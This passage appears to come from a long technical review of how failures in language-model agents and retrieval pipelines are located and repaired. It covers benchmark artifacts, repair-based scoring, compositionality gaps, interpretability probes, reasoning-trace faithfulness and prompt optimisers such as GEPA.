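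Another clue in the ALFAgent runs was that the recorded reasoning stopped at the step with the error in 310 of the 311, because the steps generated after the injection had none. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on these runs, and both scored 99.7% or more. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had received no such training, lost 4 and 9 points. The trained models had learned to look for where the reasoning stopped, which could not be seen from their original scores.

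A high score on such a benchmark therefore does not necessarily mean that a method can diagnose failures. *CoEvo-RSI* excluded the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro from its tests because attribution on them was already "nearly saturated". Clues like these could partly explain that saturation.

When a benchmark accepts a set of answers, partial credit can make a trivial rule score about as well as a model. In Aegis, the task is to list all the faulty agents in a conversation. A rule that listed every agent had an F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

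### From injected faults to natural ones

AFTraj, another benchmark in the audit, contains both injected errors and failures that agents produced on their own. The methods had to identify the first faulty turn.

| Method | All | Natural failures (55) | Injected errors (108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Classifier trained on a language model's activations | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
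| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tied overall, but only because about two thirds of the failures were injected. GPT-4.1 would be far better for a developer diagnosing natural failures. The activation classifier also came first because of the large share of injected failures, and would fall behind DeepSeek V4 Pro if they made up less than 63% of the test.

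Some of this contrast may come from the tasks. All the coding failures in the test were injected, while most of the failures on agent tasks were natural. When Xu and Gao looked only at agent tasks, the word classifier's advantage on injected errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and the remaining advantage could be due to chance. In a larger set of 468 failures on agent tasks, they compared the word classifier with one that used only features such as a turn's length and position. The word classifier was more accurate on injected errors (64% against 45%) but slightly less accurate on natural failures (58% against 63%). A turn's wording thus appears to help identify injected errors in particular.

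Injected faults are still the best way to answer some questions. Because the researcher knows where the fault began, they can measure how often an agent recovers from it, whether it spreads to later queries, and whether a method's accuracy depends on the fault's position. For example, finding that the coverage method nearly always chose hop 1 required faults at several known hops. Injection can also expose a method that fails even in simple cases.

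Results on injected failures are weak evidence of how well a method will do on natural failures. The runs in *Who&When Pro* and AgenticRAG-FP all started as successes, so they involve questions that the agent could answer. Natural failures are more common on questions that are hard for the agent, where the documents may be unclear or several steps may go wrong together. An injected failure also has at least one known repair, removing the fault, while a natural failure may have no single repair. Mistakes a model makes on its own may also look more plausible to a similar model than mistakes it was instructed to make.

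Keeping only the runs that fail adds another bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from 83% of the faults in the first AgenticRAG-FP experiment, so the 100 remaining failures are cases where recovery was unusually difficult. A few may not be due to the fault, since a language model can fail by chance when it continues a run. Pothuru and colleagues have built a control that restarts runs without a fault but have not yet reported results from it.

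### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

ReplayRCA avoids both human labels and injected errors. Canale and Soulis collected 62 natural failures from agents handling refunds, product recalls and similar work for a simulated online retailer. They chose cases where an agent failed repeatedly and rarely recovered when restarted. A second model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the situation just before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They also let it continue five times from its own original action. Then

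causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The subtraction removes successes due only to the second attempt. When the researchers replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

In one case, an agent issued several refunds but sent the customer an incomplete email. The models proposed changes at different steps, with different results.

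| Change | Successes after the change | Successes after the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up an overlooked order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Issue a different refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

In this case, repairs based on two quite different diagnoses helped, while a repair based on a third, only one step away from the best diagnosis, did harm. A benchmark that accepted only one label per failure would have counted one of the useful repairs as wrong.

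Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the best average, at +51.3 points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Requiring GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step reduced its score from 45.2 to 28.1, even though always choosing the last step does well against fixed labels. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, and some of those may have needed more than one correction.

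Agreement between models was still informative. When a model chose the step that the others chose most often, the average repair was 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 when it chose another step. A developer who can't rerun a system might therefore ask several models to choose a step and start with the one they choose most often.

The method has been tried on only one simulated business, and a single small model produced two thirds of the failures. It needs an automatic check of the final result and a way to restore each run exactly. A question-answering team could meet those requirements with reference answers and a fixed document collection, but this would be harder with the live web. Even then, a successful repair may show only that one email or query should have been different, and the developer still has to work out what change to the system would prevent the same mistake on other questions.

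## Are there components to score in a system trained as a whole?

An evaluator can correct an agent's search query or email because the system records each one as a separate action. What happens between the actions is harder to score. When one language model plans the search, reads the results and writes the answer, the log shows only the model's input and output text. Suppose the chatbot opens the current leave policy, which says 90 days, and replies "60 days". The log doesn't show whether the model misread the page or read it correctly but relied on a figure from its training.

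Developers can train a retriever and a generator together, so that errors in the final answer lead to adjustments in both. The retriever still returns passages, so an evaluator can still calculate its recall. But the retriever may have learned to favour passages that help this particular generator, including some that no person would mark as relevant, so low recall might not be a fault. Swapping in a retriever with higher recall could even make the answers worse, because the generator wasn't trained with it. A generator-based score such as eRAG would account for this, but it measures the two components together, not the retriever alone.

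### One model in place of a pipeline

Researchers in information extraction, which turns text into facts for a database, faced this problem before language models became dominant in question answering. From "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", a system should produce the triplet (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw), with the names and the relation matched to database entries. *GenIE* (Josifoski, De Cao et al., 2021) compares a pipeline of four components with a single model. The pipeline's components marked the names in the text, linked them to database entries, chose a relation for each pair of entries and checked that the text supported the result. The single model, also called GenIE, read the text and wrote out the triplets. When both were trained on the same data, GenIE had an F1 of 88.2% on one test set, compared with 60.1% for the pipeline. On a larger and harder set, the scores were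 68.9% and 42.5%.

The pipeline's errors were easy to divide by component. The first component lost 18% of the facts by overlooking a name, and up to 12 percentage points more by marking only part of one. Choosing the wrong relation added about 30 points to the errors from earlier stages. Even with a perfect relation component, the pipeline would only have matched GenIE.

GenIE had no intermediate outputs to check, and because it never marked names, it had no equivalent of the first component. Josifoski and colleagues therefore wrote a program that paired each correct triplet with the most similar one GenIE had produced. If the correct triplet was (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw), the program counted (Marie Curie, place of birth, Paris) as an entity error and (Marie Curie, place of death, Warsaw) as a relation error. These counts show how the output differs from the right answer but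 give little indication of how the model went wrong. If GenIE overlooked a sentence entirely, the program could pair the missing fact with an unrelated triplet and count both kinds of error.

The differences between the two systems in entity errors and relation errors were too small to account for GenIE's 28-point lead. Josifoski and colleagues suggest that doing each task helps the model with the other. For instance, knowing that the relation is "place of birth" makes it easier to see that "Paris" is a city and not a person. If they are right, improvements and mistakes in one ability would carry over to the other. They did not test this by changing one ability and measuring the other.

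### Asking for the parts separately

An evaluator can also test a model on the parts of a question separately, treating each sub-question as a component. A model may correctly name the country that Mount Rainier National Park is in, and the capital of the United States, but give a wrong answer when asked for the capital of the country that contains the park. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both parts right.

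In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap on four tasks, including the one about parks and capitals. It fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between the two largest sizes. The gap was smaller for models that reason in writing before they answer. It was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. Newer models have also become better at answering without written reasoning. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions this way. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died.

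A wrong answer sometimes shows where the model stopped. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that three small models recalled nearly all the individual facts in 20 two-step chains but combined only 11 or 12 of the pairs. A typical error was to give the linking fact as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

A model that answers each sub-question correctly may still fail the full question because, as *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out, one correct answer does not show that it can recall a fact reliably. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts on 80% of attempts, independently each time, and combines them perfectly. Even after answering both sub-questions correctly, it will recall both facts for the full question only 64% of the time. The resulting gap of 36% is due entirely to unreliable recall. The remedy in *Composition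 Collapse* is to check first that the model knows each fact under several wordings.

The opposite result, in which a model answers the full question correctly but fails a sub-question, is a bigger problem for treating sub-questions as components. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, questions that required combining two documents, often in different languages. One question asked what government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* had held. The model had to find Shirley Temple in one document and her post as chief of protocol in the other. The worst case was questions in Chinese, where the model had failed the first sub-question for 33% of the full questions it answered correctly. The figure was 7% for English questions with English documents.

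Shortcuts are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had removed questions that the models could answer without both documents. They also deleted parts of each document to measure how much it contributed to the answer. The first document still contributed when the model had failed the sub-question about it, so the model could evidently use information that it couldn't state when asked. A wrong answer to a sub-question is therefore weak evidence that the corresponding step failed when the model answered the full question.

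### Supplying the right intermediate answer

Gold inputs provide a stronger test. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 449 university problems, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering, with solutions by the course instructors. A language model divided each solution into steps, each a sub-question and its answer, and human experts checked the division. The solutions averaged about 11 steps. The researchers then examined Gemini 3 Flash on the problems it had failed.

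Gao and colleagues gave the model problems with all the steps up to some point and asked it the next sub-question. On the text problems, it answered about 80% to 90% of these sub-questions correctly. They conclude that missing knowledge or skill at single steps was not the main obstacle. But small error rates compound over a long chain, as with MuSiQue's multi-hop questions. At 90% accuracy per step, a model completes 11 steps without an error only 31% of the time, and at 80% only 9%. Mistakes at single steps could therefore explain many of the failures, unless the model notices and corrects them.

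Next they measured how often the model reached the right final answer with different kinds of help:

- all the steps up to some point, with their answers;
- the same sub-questions without answers;
- one step with its answer;
- one sub-question without its answer.

Answers helped the model much more than sub-questions did, especially in the middle of a solution. Giving the model one step with its answer was nearly as useful as giving it all the sub-questions up to that point. The model's main difficulty was therefore getting the intermediate results right.

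This is better evidence for a real division than separate testing, because supplying one part changed the final result. However, supplying the answer to a late step also gives away much of the work, just as gold evidence did for the retailer's system. The steps also came from the instructor's solution, and the model may have used different ones. Its own solutions to the text problems averaged 12.2 steps, compared with 10.7 for the instructors'. The experiment shows which results would have helped the model, but its original attempt may have failed at a different step.

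### Sorting wrong answers by ability

Evaluators can also break down a model's results by ability, such as counting or reading text in a picture, and tally the failures for each. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each group of four similar questions targets a single ability. The models answered every question six times without search or other tools.

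The researchers used an LLM judge, Claude Fable 5.2, to assign causes to the wrong answers. In 1,492 cases, a model had answered a question wrongly at least once. For each case, the judge read one of the wrong answers, along with the question, the reference answer and any picture, and chose a main cause. The researchers assumed that the model's other wrong answers to that question had the same cause. By this count, visual perception errors caused 73% of the 5,552 wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

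A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of the cases. Kelly and colleagues spot-checked the labels but did not have human annotators validate them. The judges' agreement is limited evidence, because both saw only the finished responses. If a model reports five keys on a ring of six, it may have missed a partly hidden key, or detected all six and miscounted.

The 73% also depends on the questions. Pictures accompanied 58% of them, and the test's makers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive reasoning about pictures and sorts failures into different categories. It attributes 53% of failures to errors in perception and 41% to errors in inferring something that the picture does not show directly.

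More convincing evidence that perception is a separate ability comes from changing how much the models reason before they answer. Kelly and colleagues report the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, this score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. The two kinds of task therefore probably depend on different processes. A developer whose system misreads charts would gain little by paying for more reasoning.

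An ability does not behave like a module that either works or doesn't. If Gemini 4 Carbon had lacked some ability, it would have tended to fail all four questions in a group. Instead, its failures were almost unrelated. Its strict score over all tasks was 80.5%, and it would have been 77.4% if success on each question had been independent of success on the others.

Different models tended to fail the same questions, though. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) treats failures shared by all models as stronger evidence of a common weakness than failures of one model, and reports that all the models it tested failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions. But the spatial group suggests that the weakness may be much narrower than the ability's name implies, so a developer who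 read only "spatial reasoning" on a report would not know what to fix.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can look for stages in the model's internal activity too. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a method called the logit lens translates the activity at each layer into the words it most resembles. Khandelwal and Pavlick used it on two-step tasks that a small Llama 3 model had solved. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens showed no sign of the director's name.

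The model apparently solved the second task without a separate middle step, although the question seems to require one. The method can miss information that the model stores in another form, but a second method gave similar results. Tasks in which the middle step appeared were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy, so its absence isn't a fault in itself. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of failures in which a model found the linking fact but its later layers often did not use it. In those cases, finding the fact and using it look like two stages.

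In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a more detailed method to RAG. They built attribution graphs, which map how much each piece of the text contributed to an answer at each layer. They first replaced parts of the network with stand-ins that express its activity as a small number of units. They then held the attention pattern fixed, which determines how much each token draws on the others. With these changes, the contributions add up, so a program could trace them back from a chosen word of the answer. Finally, they summed the contributions between each pair of tokens.

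One study compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each of three multi-hop datasets. The graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections, with contributions spread over more tokens, while a few tokens dominated the graphs for wrong answers. A classifier trained on the graphs predicted whether an answer was right with 11.5% higher accuracy, on average, than the model's own yes-or-no judgment of its answer.

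These differences don't show that the shape of a graph causes errors, because the right and wrong answers came from different questions. An easier question might produce both a better-connected graph and a right answer. Guo and colleagues therefore looked for a more specific cause and tried to change it.

Guo and colleagues took 667 questions whose passages mixed useful evidence with distractors, and divided the tokens into groups, such as question tokens and answer tokens that matched the retrieved text. The flow of information between these groups is the closest thing to a component in this approach. When the answer was right, more of the activity in the early layers was in connections within the question, whereas when it was wrong, more went directly from the question to words that matched the passages. They interpret the pattern in wrong answers as a failure to work out what the question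 required before using the evidence.

To test their explanation, they changed the model's attention while it was answering:

- In the early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5.
- In the same layers, they halved attention to the retrieved passages.
- In the later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the model's own text by 1.5.

Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 questions. This supports the explanation better than the graphs alone do, but the researchers apparently used the same 667 questions to find the pattern and to test the remedy. They also compared the unchanged model only with one that had all three changes, so the result does not show which change helped. Emphasising the question might help for reasons unrelated to the original errors. A control with the same changes in other layers, or to other tokens, would have made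 the division more convincing.

### Can a written trace serve as a record of stages?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each written step could be scored as the output of a component, but the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for a reasoning trace that does: changing the trace must change the answer, the trace must be enough to determine the answer, and it must include everything in the prompt that influenced the answer. Checking the steps against the retrieved passages, as in GRACE, does not test these conditions, because a step can be true without having influenced the answer.

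The first condition often held in an experiment designed to favour it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models chains of two to six made-up facts, which the models could not have learned in training. The models were told to write down each intermediate result. The researchers then ran a second version in which one fact led to a different result. They copied the model's internal activity at that written step from this run into the original one and checked whether the final answer changed to the one they had predicted.

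It did so in 76.9% of cases for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 11.3% when they copied the activity to a random position. The figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was 54.8%, and it fell from 68% with two facts to 30% with six. Editing only the written word gave higher figures for both models (88.2% for the larger one), so tests that only edit the text may overstate how much a model depends on its written steps.

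With ordinary questions, the answer can depend much less on the trace. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) put an error into one step of correct solutions by the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then made the model continue from there. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of runs on school mathematics, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error differed between the datasets, but further tests with matched errors showed that task difficulty mattered far more.

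A model that still gets the right answer may have ignored the altered step or corrected it. Jia and Mu had an LLM judge classify these runs, and it counted between 4% and 89% of them as ignoring the step, depending on its instructions. Two people labelled a sample of 500 runs, and their labels agreed best with the judge's when it had the instructions that produced the 89% figure. So on easy questions, an evaluator who marks a written step as faulty may be marking a step the model didn't use.

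It is also hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by restarting a model many times from before and after the step and comparing how often it reached the same final answer. In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of a point. The first remark had no effect, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

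LLM judges that read such traces identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed. A judge trained for the task came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but remained far from it when the answer was right. Developers mostly read traces to explain wrong answers, so the result for wrong answers is encouraging, though Du and colleagues worked mainly with small models on mathematics problems.

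## Does knowing the faulty component lead to a better system?

Finding the faulty component costs money for labels, model calls or both. A team could instead spend that money on trying changes and keeping whatever raises the score. Diagnosis is therefore worth paying for only if it leads to a better repair than the team would have chosen without it.

### Trying thousands of combinations

Carnegie Mellon researchers who had used gold inputs to diagnose JAVELIN later built a tool that improves a system without diagnosing it. Configuration Space Exploration, published in 2013, assembles pipelines from interchangeable components, runs them on the same questions and keeps the best one. The researchers tried it on the 2006 questions from TREC Genomics, a contest in which systems searched biomedical articles for passages that answered questions. The tool had 12 components in 32 configured versions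 and ran about 2,700 pipelines in 24 hours on 30 computers.

The median pipeline had a mean average precision of 0.477 for finding documents, compared with 0.308 for the median contest entry. The best pipeline was only slightly ahead of the best entry, at 0.565 against 0.544. For passages, the best pipeline scored 0.18 and the best entry 0.15. The gap between the medians is partly due to the researchers having chosen their components from published work, while the entries came from many teams of varying skill. The best of 2,700 scores on one set of questions is also likely to be a little too high by chance.

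The result gives some support to judging systems by their final score, since the search improved the output without anyone identifying the faulty component. But the output here was a list of passages. In a system that also writes answers, the same measures would be component scores, and better retrieval might not improve the answers. The search also depended on separable components with common data formats, and on labels for documents and passages.

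Comparing any two pipelines that differed in only one component also tested that component. Such comparisons can reveal effective combinations that testing each component separately would miss. In a later contest on questions from Yahoo! Answers, the best automatic system combined a neural model with the older BM25 formula, although neither was competitive by itself.

Trying every pipeline is harder with today's agents. Hsu and colleagues put the cost of running a GPT-5 agent once on 830 questions at $400. At that price, trying 2,700 pipelines would cost about $1.1 million. Diagnosing the faulty component could save much of that money, because the team would know which changes to try first.

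### What a diagnosis was worth in one system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) measured the value of different repairs before anyone built them. Their system captioned photographs. A visual detector listed the objects and activities it recognised, a language model generated 500 possible captions from that list alone, and a reranker chose the best one.

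The researchers paid online workers to do what a better component would do. Workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The system then continued from the corrected output, and other workers judged the final captions for 1,000 photographs. The costs in the table are for the run with all three corrections.

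| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain | Cost of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 points | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 points | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 points | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 points | $1,600 |

Judging the final captions cost another $250, so the component corrections cost more than six times as much as the end-to-end evaluation. More than half of the money for corrections was spent on the language model, which was the least useful component to repair.

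The system's designers had expected the visual detector to matter more than the reranker. If they had acted on that belief and built a perfect detector, they would have gained 10.2 points, compared with 15.8 from a reranker that chose as well as the workers did. The diagnosis could therefore have gained them up to 5.6 more points, assuming both components were equally hard to improve. Real repairs would gain less, because no reranker would choose that well.

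A less reliable diagnosis would have helped much less. A tool that identifies the reranker some of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two components at random would have to be right 44% of the time to match the designers' guess. With the 57.8% accuracy that Leung and colleagues' tool achieved on RAG errors, it would raise the expected gain by only 1.4 points.

### How a better component can fail to help

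Correcting the captioning system's list of activities left the share of satisfactory captions almost unchanged, at 57.1%. The language model often could not write a sensible sentence with the corrected words, and produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office". In another case, the detector correctly listed a horse, but the scene was so unusual that the language model never wrote a caption describing it. Similarly, Bilotti and Nyberg's extractor did not benefit from better search results when it missed the sentence placing the Salton Sea in California.

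A repair can also have no visible effect because the output has a second fault. Nushi and colleagues found that most captions with language mistakes had other problems too, so correcting the language alone rarely made them satisfactory. Even a perfect reranker could not help with the 19.2% of photographs for which most workers found no suitable caption among the ten they were offered. Those photographs required improvements to the earlier components, which is why making all three corrections together worked much better than correcting the reranker alone.

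Correcting one component's error sometimes makes the system's output worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the word, the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead, which was less accurate than the original. Nushi and colleagues explain that a later component may be tuned to the errors of an earlier one, and may fail in new ways when those errors disappear. In a RAG system, a generator instructed to rely less on retrieved passages because the retriever was poor might still ignore them after the retriever improves.

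These cases are a good reason to test a repair in the whole system before building it. On average, though, the captioning components barely interfered with one another. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything.

### Repairing one failed run at a time

Language models can now propose the corrections that Nushi and colleagues paid workers to make. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model suggests three small corrections to each step of a failed run. The tool works out whether the rest of the run would succeed after each correction. If it would, the tool counts the step as responsible for the failure. If several corrections to a step succeed, it keeps the one that changes the least text.

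The researchers compared CausalFlow with two methods that do not test individual steps. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer. In Self-Reflection, the model describes its mistakes and then answers again.

| Benchmark | Failures repaired: CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection | Final accuracy: CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% | 88.1% | 87.0% | 90.2% |
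| MBPP (programming) | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% | 76.4% | 90.3% | 78.9% |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% | 55.1% | 37.4% | 37.0% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 61.6% | 33.5% | 31.4% |

CausalFlow did far better on the two sets of web questions and worse on programming, where rewriting the whole program worked well. The programming figures are approximate because CausalFlow's published counts of successes and failures add up to more than its total. Repairs were rarest on SealQA Hard, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to missing information that a small correction couldn't supply.

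The comparison on web questions gave CausalFlow two advantages that the table does not show. First, CausalFlow worked only on runs that had already failed, so it could not spoil a right answer. Self-Refine started with 92 right answers on SealQA Hard and repaired 27 wrong ones, but ended with about 95, so it must have turned about 24 right answers into wrong ones. In a live system, where wrong answers are not marked in advance, CausalFlow would need some way to find them. Second, the rival methods were limited to the pages from a single round of searching, while CausalFlow could propose a different query.

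Most of the repairs were also predictions. The tool reran the corrected program on the programming tasks, but on the other three benchmarks a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also distinguish between rerun and predicted repairs in their review of such methods. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each set of web questions. Excluding unclear cases, they found 91% sound on SealQA Hard and 86% on MedBrowseComp, which would lower the repair rates to about 20% and 38%.

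The model that proposed corrections could also see the right answer, but was told not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp. It rose slightly on programming tasks, where running the tests gives enough guidance. The SealQA comparison covered only 21 failed runs, but it suggests successful correction on hard web questions depended heavily on seeing the right answer, which a developer may not have.

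Keeping the records needed for diagnosis can also reduce accuracy. CausalFlow requires the agent to log its work as separate steps of fixed types, and on GSM8K this format cut accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs then brought it back to 88.1%, so there was no net gain in accuracy, but they also produced corrected steps that might be useful for training.

The method is cheap, at about 5 cents per repair on programming and 51 cents on SealQA Hard. These figures are each benchmark's total bill, including the original runs, divided by the number of repairs. No one had to label the steps, though the benchmarks supplied reference answers or tests.

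### Changing the design instead of the run

A developer may not need to diagnose each failure if many failures have the same cause. Diehl and Lim (2026) observe in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* that agents often find the right evidence but carry an earlier mistake into the answer. One of their questions asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The documents name his mother, Eleanor de Bohun, and her sister Mary. An agent tried the question five times, and each time it read both facts but answered with the mother's name.

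During the search, the agent in their system, EIR, lists what it has concluded and what it still needs, and uses these lists to choose the next document. EIR separately stores the exact text of everything the agent reads. When the search ends, the model answers in a new call that receives only the question and the stored text, so a wrong conclusion can affect the answer only by changing which documents the agent reads.

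Diehl and Lim compared EIR with two methods that look for errors in each run. Agentic SSR checks the reasoning behind every action and rewrites the weakest part if the checks fail. Reflexion gives the agent up to five attempts in all and, after each failure, written feedback on what went wrong. The table shows results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, for which the agents had to search 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs. The direct method searches and answers without correction.

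| Method | F1 with GPT-4.1 Mini | Model calls per question | F1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48.3 | 6.2 | 57.1 | 6.3 |
| EIR | 61.7 | 7.6 | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| Agentic SSR | 49.1 | 70.3 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
| Reflexion | 57.0 | 27.9 | 62.2 | 32.6 |

Agentic SSR made seven to nine times as many calls as EIR and scored lower with both models. Reflexion scored slightly higher than EIR with Haiku, but the test helped it by stopping it as soon as an answer matched the reference. When the benchmarks supplied 10 or 20 paragraphs with each question, EIR averaged 4.85 calls, compared with 35.3 for Agentic SSR and 12.4 for Reflexion. EIR had a higher F1 than Agentic SSR in all six combinations of model and dataset, and clearly beat Reflexion in five.

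The best evidence for the design change comes from comparing two answers from the same run. In the Wikipedia test, the fresh call's answers scored 21.2 F1 points higher than those GPT-4.1 Mini had submitted during its search, and 6.9 points higher for Haiku. Some of that gain may come from runs where the agent reached its limit before submitting an answer. When the systems were given a small set of paragraphs, a single call that read them all did about as well as EIR on two of the three datasets, so the selective search added little there.

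Diehl and Lim also measured how much better retrieval could help. In about 21% of questions across the supplied-paragraph tests, EIR missed some of the evidence and the final answer was not an exact match. When they added the missing paragraphs and repeated the final call, 26.8% of those answers became exact matches, compared with 1.4% when they repeated the call without adding them. Knowing exactly which paragraphs were missing would therefore have raised the overall score by a little over 5 points. Letting the model choose up to two more paragraphs raised it by only 2.1 points, used about 37% more calls and made some right answers wrong. The diagnosis that evidence was missing was correct in these cases, but most of the possible improvement depended on knowing which evidence was missing.

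In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read runs of multi-agent systems to look for common causes of failure. Their taxonomy, MAST, sorts failures into 14 kinds, such as ignoring an assigned role, repeating steps or failing to check the result. Experts each spent more than 20 hours annotating 150 runs.

Cemri and colleagues then changed the design of ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. In one version, they rewrote the role instructions so that a single agent had the final say, with a reported gain of 9.4%. In another, they replaced the one-way workflow with one that could loop back to earlier stages, with a reported gain of 15.6%. They still concluded that such fixes were not enough to make the systems reliable.

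Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the changes applied to the whole system, while the failure labels came from reading finished runs. The gains show that the new designs worked better, but not that the labelled faults caused the original failures. A loop gives agents more chances to correct any kind of mistake, including those MAST does not cover. They also note that verification faults were common even in successful runs, so counting them only in failed runs could exaggerate their importance.

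### Tuning every component from the final score

Optimisers automate the choice of repairs. They change the instructions or weights of a system's language models, run the system and keep changes that improve its score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that uses traces as well as scores. It runs the system on a few training questions and gives a language model one component's instructions, the traces, the scores and any written feedback from the grader. The model proposes new instructions for that component. If the whole system then scores higher on the same questions, GEPA adds the new version to its pool of versions and tests it on a larger set.

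GEPA revises the components in rotation, without identifying which one is at fault, and uses the final score to judge whether a change was worthwhile. The trace helps it find what to change within a component. For example, a system for HotpotQA began with a one-line instruction to produce a second search query. GEPA expanded this into detailed advice to look for documents the first search had missed and to avoid rephrasing the original question. Under this advice, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the new query should name the region.

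With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the HotpotQA score from 38 to 69, while three other prompt optimisers reached 58 to 62. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B, a smaller model that scored 42.3 before tuning. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, adjusts the model's weights, and MIPROv2 searches for good instructions and worked examples. The averages cover HotpotQA and three other tasks: checking facts, following instructions and protecting private information.

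| Optimiser | Main guide | HotpotQA score | Average gain on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Final scores | 43.3 | 2.3 points |
| MIPROv2 | Final scores | 55.3 | 6.3 points |
| GEPA, always revising the best version so far | Traces and final scores | 58.3 | 6.0 points |
| GEPA, revising a varied pool of versions | Traces and final scores | 62.3 | 12.4 points |

GEPA showed its full advantage only when it also kept versions that were best on particular questions. When it always revised its best version, it gained about as much on average as MIPROv2 (third row), although it still read the traces. This suggests that the traces alone don't explain GEPA's lead. Keeping those other versions may work well only if GEPA also reads traces, but these results don't separate the two effects.

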